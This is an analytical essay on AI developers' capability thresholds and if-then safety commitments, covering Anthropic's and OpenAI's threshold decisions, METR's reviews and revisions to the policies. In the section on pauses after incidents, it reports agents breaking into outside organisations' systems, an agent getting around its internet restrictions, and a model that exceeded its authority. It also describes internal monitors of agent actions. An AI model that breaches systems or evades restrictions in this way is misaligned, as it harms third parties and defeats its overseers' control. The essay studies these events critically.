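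Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, defended anticipatory ethics in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He conceded that it has a poor record when it makes unconditional predictions, such as the claim that synthetic media would destroy democracy, and proposed asking only conditional questions. For example, AI agents might stall for years because they are too unreliable, become as good at using a computer as a competent person, or become far better. An ethicist can work out what would follow in each case without deciding which is most likely.

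He limits the method to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. Within that horizon, he thinks ethicists can prepare something like standard operating procedures that others could adapt at short notice. He gives the example of biased algorithms. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities. The harm has been smaller than their warnings suggested, which he attributes partly to the warnings. That may be so, but the harm would also be smaller than predicted if the warnings had been exaggerated.

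Lazar does not discuss capability thresholds, but an if-then commitment is very nearly one of his prepared procedures. His defence is weaker on two points when a company writes the commitment. First, a firm that warns of what its next model might do is also advertising the model, which undercuts his claim that conditional projections can't plausibly add to hype. Second, the horizon depends on holding society roughly fixed. Lazar believes that even transformative AI lies within it, since it will probably resemble today's systems and come from the same companies, but he admits that reasonable experts disagree. He also grants that if AI is going to affect everything, holding the rest of the world constant becomes the riskier assumption. A threshold for automated AI research carries much more of that risk than one for biological weapons.

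### Tripwires and flood defences

The most direct argument that thresholds can work without forecasts comes from emergency planning. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticise governments for ranking risks by predicted likelihood and impact, then preparing for those at the top. Influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans made no allowance for transmission by people without symptoms, a defining feature of Covid-19. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead, or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years.

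The alternative is to monitor and adapt, an approach known as decision making under deep uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues list American defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection among the fields it has shaped. Planners look for measures that would be useful across many possible futures, agree on signposts to watch, and revise the plan when conditions pass one. For a flood barrier, this means working out how high the sea can rise before the barrier stops giving the required protection, and what to build then. Both answers are the same whether the sea reaches that height in 2060 or 2110, and the date matters only for deciding when to start work.

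If-then commitments apply the same logic to AI. They specify who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed, so tests serve as "tripwires rather than forecasts". This answers one version of the STS objection, since developers that disagree about timing can still adopt the same threshold.

Mengesha and colleagues say only that the commitments "partially escape" the reliance on prediction, and the comparison with flooding suggests why. A tide gauge measures the thing that does the damage. Engineers understand how high water gets past a barrier and know how to build a higher one, and the sea rises slowly enough to leave them time. AI developers have to supply each of these by judgement. They need to predict:

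- which ability leads to which harm;
- which test can stand for that ability;
- which safeguards will be enough;
- how much time will pass between the warning and the danger.

Developers can misjudge the link between ability and harm in two ways. If remote advice can't get a novice through the laboratory work, or DNA screening already blocks the route, the developer restricts a model unnecessarily. Leaving out a path to harm is a more serious error, because a threshold on one path gives no warning about another. The American emergency agency FEMA once planned around fifteen national scenarios, twelve of which concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues think this skewed the resulting list of capabilities the country needed.

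Their own remedy is to stop choosing scenarios by likelihood. They take four classes of threat (biological, cyber, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power), describe each along three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then ask which government powers would help in the most scenarios. In a pilot, the general ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. If that result holds, a government could start preparing before it had settled how likely each scenario was. The evidence is thin, because the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. But the method shows how a planner can rely less on a single prediction of the future, and a developer could also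 use it to look for threat models it has missed. Deciding which dangers then deserve a threshold is partly a question of values.

### The zone of ambiguity

Developers have had the most trouble inferring a model's abilities from its test results, and biology is the best-documented case. Anthropic (2026) described that case in February, when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models had clearly come close to some of them, but it could not tell whether they had crossed them.

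By then the models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests were also too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It sought better evidence, including by supporting "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people do physical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

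A trial that Hong and colleagues published in the same month is an example of the better evidence. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025, and measured how many completed a set of laboratory tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent succeeded, against 6.6 per cent in the group without. This is close to the best of Karnofsky's substitutes for the experiment nobody can run. In its post, Anthropic does not name the trial it supported, but this one matches the description and the timing, so it is probably the same trial.

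The result is somewhat reassuring about the models tested. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it. With numbers that small, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the group without AI to about six in favour of the group with it. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift unlikely, but it can't exclude one that nearly doubles a novice's chance of finishing, from 6.6 to about 12.7 per cent. Whether that would amount to a dangerous ability depends on the threshold. Karnofsky suggested 10 per cent, and a trial of this size can't reliably distinguish 7 per cent from 12.

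A trial of one model can show even less about later models. No established rule converts an improvement in a model's test scores into an improvement in what a novice achieves in the lab. A much better model might still have almost no effect if the obstacle is manual skill, but the next model might remove the obstacle if it is poor troubleshooting advice. A new trial would measure the effect only for the model it used, and the results would come some months after stronger models had appeared.

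Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by acting as if its models had crossed the threshold and applying the safeguards anyway. A developer that does this can act once its test no longer rules out a crossing, even if the test can't accurately show one. Anthropic could do this because the safeguards had a reasonable cost and it could still sell the model. Few developers would do the same on ambiguous evidence if the promised response were to stop. The ambiguity also did more damage outside the company than inside it. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own doubts weakened the case. Mengesha and colleagues see the same problem in climate negotiations, where disagreement over where a limit lies, or whether the world has passed it, can block joint action.

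### Safeguards and politics

The "then" half of a commitment is also a prediction. In 2023 Anthropic detailed its second and third safety levels but deliberately left the higher ones mostly blank, because it was hard to specify protections for models several generations away. The prediction held up for the third level. The company developed filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it reported that the whole standard had proved feasible. At higher levels, it came to doubt that it could meet the requirements alone. It cites a report on protecting model weights in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, judged that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

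Anthropic's original policy also relied on a political forecast. The company knew that one firm couldn't achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and it expected that by the time they were necessary, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help. By its own account, this did not happen. Models improved quickly, government action on safety moved slowly, and policymakers shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. A threshold can accurately identify a danger and still fail if the response depends on help that nobody has organised. Flood planning is less exposed to this problem because the authority that monitors water levels can usually also commission flood barriers.

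### How much warning a tripwire gives

Setting a threshold doesn't require predicting when a model will reach it, but it does require assuming how fast capabilities will grow. Suppose that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months and that a developer tests every six months. If the model passes the threshold just after a test, that length can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, before the next one. If the developer then needs another six months to prepare its safeguards, the length can grow by a factor of 8 over the full twelve months. To be safe, the threshold has to be an eighth of the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks, the threshold has to be set at 5 hours.

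| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 16.0 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8.0 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

A margin can turn out to be too small if progress is faster than expected. Suppose the developer sets the alarm at 5 hours, expecting a doubling every four months, but progress speeds up to a doubling every three. The model then gets from 5 hours to 40 in nine months, and in the worst case the safeguards arrive three months late. If the developer had built the safeguards in advance, the margin would only have needed to cover the six months between tests, a factor of 4 even at the faster speed. Preparing early therefore makes a tripwire less dependent on forecasts, as well as making it easier to respond.

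Developers can also test more often. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In that time, a model's task length would grow by between 1.7 and 2.8 times if it doubled every four months. Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided relying on the calendar by tying tests to effective compute. That protects against a sudden rise in spending, but the reliability of a buffer measured in compute depends on the assumption about how much the extra compute improves a model's abilities.

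Task length is itself a proxy. A model that can work alone for twice as long does not necessarily give twice as much help to someone growing cells, so the arithmetic applies more naturally to cyberattacks and AI research than to biology. The arithmetic also relies on an exponential extrapolation of the sort Nordmann mocked, but it uses the curve more modestly than the workshop minutes did, to set the size of a safety margin rather than to predict what the world will look like. A developer that overestimates the speed of progress gets its warning early, while one that underestimates it may get no useful warning. Developers should therefore choose a speed at the fast end of what seems credible and say that they have done so. Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly recommends that governments label the assumptions behind AI policy and consider a policy's downsides if one of them,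 such as steady growth in AI performance, proved false.

### The part of the objection that survives

Thresholds do not depend on forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive, apart from the assumption about speed, but they do largely depend on one story about how it will do harm. This matters less in biology, where the story consists of familiar parts that researchers can examine one at a time, as Hong and colleagues did with novices' laboratory work. The answers may be slow and imprecise, but they concern things that already exist, and Nordmann's own recommendation of vigilance would cover most of this work. The dependence matters more for automated AI research, because the harm, the test and the remedy all depend on a world that the technology would already have changed, and no laboratory trial can reproduce that world.

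The founders of anticipatory governance would add more scenarios. A developer could write several threat models for the same ability, have people who doubt the favoured one write some of them, and record in advance which results would count against each. It would keep its thresholds, but it could also notice if it had based them on the wrong threat model, which it could not do with only one.

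## What happened when thresholds were reached?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether a model had reached one of their thresholds. The cases concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In 2026 both companies also halted some of their work for a reason outside the thresholds, after AI agents they were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

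### Anthropic's third safety level

When the first case came up, Anthropic still assigned each model to a safety level, and all its models so far had been at ASL-2, the second level. ASL-3 required stronger filters against misuse and better protection of the model's weights. One ability that triggered ASL-3 was giving significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical education. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, Anthropic could release a model that was far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 was appropriate. It could also release a model that had passed a threshold, if it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

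In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it could not rule out as having crossed a capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, had the final say. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place for the release but left open whether the model needed them. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes the safeguards as being for models that had met the threshold, but Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had met it.

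The activation was a precaution, but the written rule led to it. Because the model might have crossed the threshold, the rule allowed its release only if the developer treated it as if it had. This case comes closest to the if-then commitment that Karnofsky described.

### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version requires adequate safeguards before release for any model rated High in a risk category, and also during development for any model rated Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

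OpenAI first used the High rating for biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer for the user. The company chose the rating as a precaution, acknowledging in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It launched the product with refusal training, automated monitoring of conversations and penalties for accounts that broke the rules.

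OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that this coding model, released on 5 February 2026, was the first the company treated as High for cyberattack capability, again as a precaution.

In all three cases, the developers thus activated safeguards because they could not show that the model fell short of the threshold. This makes the ratings less informative, because an outsider can't tell from a precautionary High rating whether the company thinks the model almost certainly has the capability or has only a one-in-twenty chance of having it.

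Precautionary safeguards also obstruct more legitimate users in cybersecurity than in biology. Few customers have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but people who defend computer networks look for the same weaknesses as people who attack them. A filter that blocks attackers also blocks many defenders, so developers have an incentive to grant some users more access than others.

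### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI reserves the Critical rating in cybersecurity for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In the April 2025 edition of its framework, the company had not worked out which safeguards such a model would need, and it committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had.

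On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its unreleased flagship, would reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), about seven months after it first rated a model High in the same category.

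Two days later OpenAI began releasing it, first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT subscribers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic released two variants of the same underlying model on 9 November and likewise restricts one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

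A Critical rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, and OpenAI's rule permits release if the safeguards are good enough. It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. The company stopped only the work that fell short of the new controls. The rule allowed this if those controls amounted to the missing standard for Critical models.

OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold in advance, but not all of the safeguards that a Critical model would require. It was still settling them when such a model was nearly ready to sell, and it began the release 27 days after its first public warning.

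### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is mostly about how the company itself uses a model, while the thresholds for biology and cyberattacks concern what a customer or a thief might do with one. If AI greatly speeds up the building of better AI, every other danger arrives sooner and people have less time to prepare.

In spring 2025 Anthropic planned to treat this danger much as it treated weapons. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that the company would add new security protections before releasing a model that could do the job of one of its entry-level researchers or might speed up progress too much. By the time the threshold became a practical issue, a different policy was in force. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company can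 meet the threshold in two ways.

One threshold is for Anthropic to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. Anthropic was some way from reaching it. By August, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, for 26 per cent of the AI research and development work that Anthropic measured, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1 per cent in February. Claude was still not fully autonomous in any area.

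The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" capabilities improving at double the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and at double the rate it would expect now without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

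Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. A company that has doubled its rate would increase it 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. If its computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). The company would therefore have to triple the pace of its algorithmic progress to double its overall pace. Its researchers would probably have to become more than three times as productive, because, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

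Nobody can measure this ability by testing a single model, because a company's pace of progress depends on how many copies of its models it runs, what it gives them to do and how well its staff use them. Estimating that pace takes months of internal data.

### The August report and METR's investigation

Under the policy, Anthropic presents its evidence in risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in the February report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

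In the August report, which covered models as of 15 July, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. It wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that other causes had produced the speed-up of 2025, although it thought its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and it published two reports on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. They had read a private version of the August report, whose figures, by their calculation, implied an acceleration of 1.97 times (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging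 Indicators*, 2026). They also concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

A factor of 1.97 falls short of 2 by about 11 days of baseline progress in a year, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. But "less than a factor of 2" would have been just as true of 1.2, so readers of the public report could not tell how close the figure was to 2. On 12 September, a few weeks after the report, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically since about the summer, and called for the industry to slow down.

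The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the period after July. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR combined the scores into Anthropic's version of a public capability index and estimated that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

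The unreleased models made a noticeable difference. Three of them had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the gap between that figure and METR's to the newer models that METR included. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed.

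| Who made the estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public risk report | Less than 2 times | Models as of mid-July |
| METR, from the private risk report | 1.97 times | The same models |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Index scores without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, from index scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Index scores with those models |
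| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Scores, other internal data and interviews |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it stressed was very uncertain, was that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a faster worker doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

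In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text. Her reading is reasonable if the comparison is with Anthropic's earlier pace, since the uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.9 from 2.

The second baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. If 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, Anthropic without AI would be moving 1.18 times as fast as before, and its actual pace is only about 1.6 times that. To double the second baseline, it would have to reach about 2.4 times its old pace. At 2.8 times, the top of METR's range, it would meet the threshold under both baselines. The first baseline is also uncertain, because METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If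 so, the fastest earlier rate was higher and the true multiple is lower. On the public evidence, one could reasonably place Anthropic on either side of the threshold.

However, only a small part of the evidence is public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like. It is fairly independent because it is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

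Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reprinted. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The argument has some merit, because an explanation of how AI speeds up AI research is partly a set of instructions for doing it. Publishing all the evidence may therefore spread the danger that the threshold is about.

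### A determination in a share prospectus

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy. The answer came five days later, in an amendment to its share prospectus. Zinner compared the successive versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had failed to recognise one in time before, and stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
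- On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and by what it expected from future models, and not by what it had observed in current ones.

The last version also omitted an earlier sentence saying that none of Anthropic's current models exceeded the threshold. The day before, the company had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

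In the earlier cases, the developers did not know whether a current model had a dangerous ability. Here, Anthropic declared a threshold met largely because of models it had not yet built. The policy sensibly allows this, because benchmark scores can show that research has sped up only after it has happened, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But a forecast was part of the trigger, which weakens the claim that thresholds work as tripwires and need no forecast. Outsiders cannot examine that forecast. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that redactions kept it from discussing, and Anthropic did not state which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

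The public probably learned of the determination sooner because Anthropic was selling shares. The policy did not require Anthropic to announce a crossing at once, and after August the next of its regular risk reports, which discuss the thresholds, could have come as late as February. Investors are entitled to quicker and more careful disclosure. Companies often revise a prospectus after questions from the regulator, according to National Law Review, and sometimes because of new developments or a decision by management. Nobody outside knows which of these explains the change.

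### What Anthropic did next

For a company that meets this threshold, the policy contains a list of things that Anthropic plans to do:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- assess Claude's behaviour and inclinations systematically, and test the methods of assessment;
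- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes put together;
- publish its progress on all this in risk reports, with at least one independent reviewer.

The list does not include a pause. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors. For example, it would delay if it had built, or was about to build, a model that crosses the threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. A company would probably struggle to get clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic must have an outsider review a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and by its account none had. METR had reviewed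 the August report anyway.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei announced two measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The company also moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and may delay it further if its safety work is not far enough along. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

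The policy required neither the delay nor the waiting period. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus of 26 October, so it can't have been a response to the formal determination. The waiting period came after the determination, but the policy's plans for the threshold don't mention it. Those plans do include security and monitoring, which Anthropic worked on during that time. Some of the monitoring was running before the threshold. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked each action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. That is substantial oversight of one platform, but the policy aims to cover all critical development work.

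A 14-day wait slows research more when new models arrive more often and improve more on their predecessors. The three unreleased models finished training roughly six weeks apart. If each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the last, using the old one for the first two weeks of a six-week cycle costs Anthropic about 6 per cent of its progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer inadequate. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step. He recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which is longer than the recent interval between models.

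Both measures are hard to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. It accepts that the company probably did move the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also took the measures unilaterally, which is more than Mowshowitz had expected from the October filing. They went somewhat beyond what its policy required, by an amount the company chose.

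### Pauses after incidents

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR's separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

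OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. These pauses overlapped with the controls it was introducing because Astra might be Critical, so the effects of the pauses and the controls are hard to separate.

In September, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that an incident on 20 September triggered the pause, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*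 (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

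These stops interrupted more work than any of the threshold decisions had, although the companies' written thresholds did not clearly require them. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, but it concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and a break-in at another company falls well short of that. OpenAI's cyber ratings measure how capable a model is of carrying out an attack, but GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was that it exceeded its instructions. Thresholds based on ability alone miss a model that has modest abilities but uses them without permission.

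The evidence was also much clearer after an incident. Nobody had to estimate uplift or fit a trend line, because a victim existed and, in OpenAI's case, had already gone public. There were no finished safeguards to deploy, so stopping was the obvious response. Both companies were learning from their mistakes, as Collingridge advised, and could do so because the mistakes were small.

No written rule specified when either company should start again. OpenAI committed to resuming training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic will begin its delayed training run when it is satisfied with its progress. Neither condition depends on a result that an outsider could check.

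## Are revisions of the policies learning or shifting goalposts?

Anticipatory governance asks institutions to change their rules as they learn. A developer still using its 2023 policy unaltered in 2026 would have ignored three years of surprises. But an if-then commitment has value only if the developer keeps it when doing so goes against its interests, and by then the developer will usually have noticed some real faults in the rule. Outsiders reading the revised policy have to work out whether the developer learned something or wanted to avoid the commitment.

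In the cost illustration, shifting goalposts can make a conditional policy worse than restricting now. A developer that made its promised response 95 per cent of the time had an average cost of 6.85, against 10 for restricting now. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that it rewrites the rule when the rule is about to bind, the probability of the promised response falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the expected cost rises to about 12.3. But a rule that nobody can change would preserve mistakes like Kehoe's limit for lead.

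Five questions help to separate the two kinds of revision:

- Does the developer cite evidence that it did not have when it wrote the old rule?
- Did it make the change well before any model came near the threshold, or just as one did?
- Does the new rule ask more of the developer, or less?
- Could anyone object before the change took effect, apart from the people who proposed it?
- Did the developer openly report how well it had kept the old promise?

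No single sign shows whether a revision reflects learning or shifting goalposts. Timing is the easiest sign to misread. A developer learns most about a threshold when a model is close to it, so honest corrections and convenient ones will often come at about the same time. A stricter rule is not always better, since it may take staff away from more useful safety work. The worst case is a revision that loosens a rule just before it would have applied, for a reason the developer could have given when it wrote the rule.

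### Anthropic's revisions up to 2025

On 15 October 2024, alongside version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic published a review of the first year that listed four ways it had fallen short of the original text. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required it to. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. It judged the resulting risk minimal in every case.

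After reviewing its own compliance, Anthropic mostly changed the rules to fit its practice. Version 2.0 lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. Autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing.

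Anthropic's reasons came from a year of using the policy. Teams had been testing every three months when they could have used that time to improve the tests, and the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. The same version added a threshold for AI research, so it was not looser in every respect.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the current one. Anthropic recorded this decision in the policy's changelog, explaining that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. On its public update page, it announced the new thresholds and a new promise to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but did not mention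 the dropped commitment. Seven weeks later it activated ASL-3, at which point the old commitment would have required it to have tests for ASL-4.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before ASL-3 did. It changed the rules on insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights for themselves or for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had required protection against all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

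It did explain the change. The biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the filters) than through theft, and few employees could steal a model. The danger from automated AI research comes from sabotage by the AI systems themselves and does not generally depend on theft.

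These are arguments about the threat model, and Anthropic could have made them when it rewrote the standard seven months earlier. Instead, Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the week before the standard took effect, and cited no new test result or incident. The first argument is also weaker than it looks, because a company can patch a jailbreak, but if a thief publishes the weights, everyone permanently has access to an unguarded model. A kinder reading is that Anthropic examined its standard closely only when it had to certify compliance, and found wording that was stricter than it had intended.

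### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework loosened the company's commitment in a different way, by making it depend on other companies. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

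Over about two years, the exceptions in other developers' policies widened from emergencies to ordinary competition. Anthropic's first policy envisaged a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. By version 2.0, a footnote allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if any rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

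If every developer has such a clause, a single careless release can weaken all their policies. Suppose nine developers, the number whose policies contained capability thresholds at METR's last count, each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping adequate safeguards for a year. The chance that all nine do so is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent, so in more than a third of years at least one would give the others a reason to relax. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but the condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

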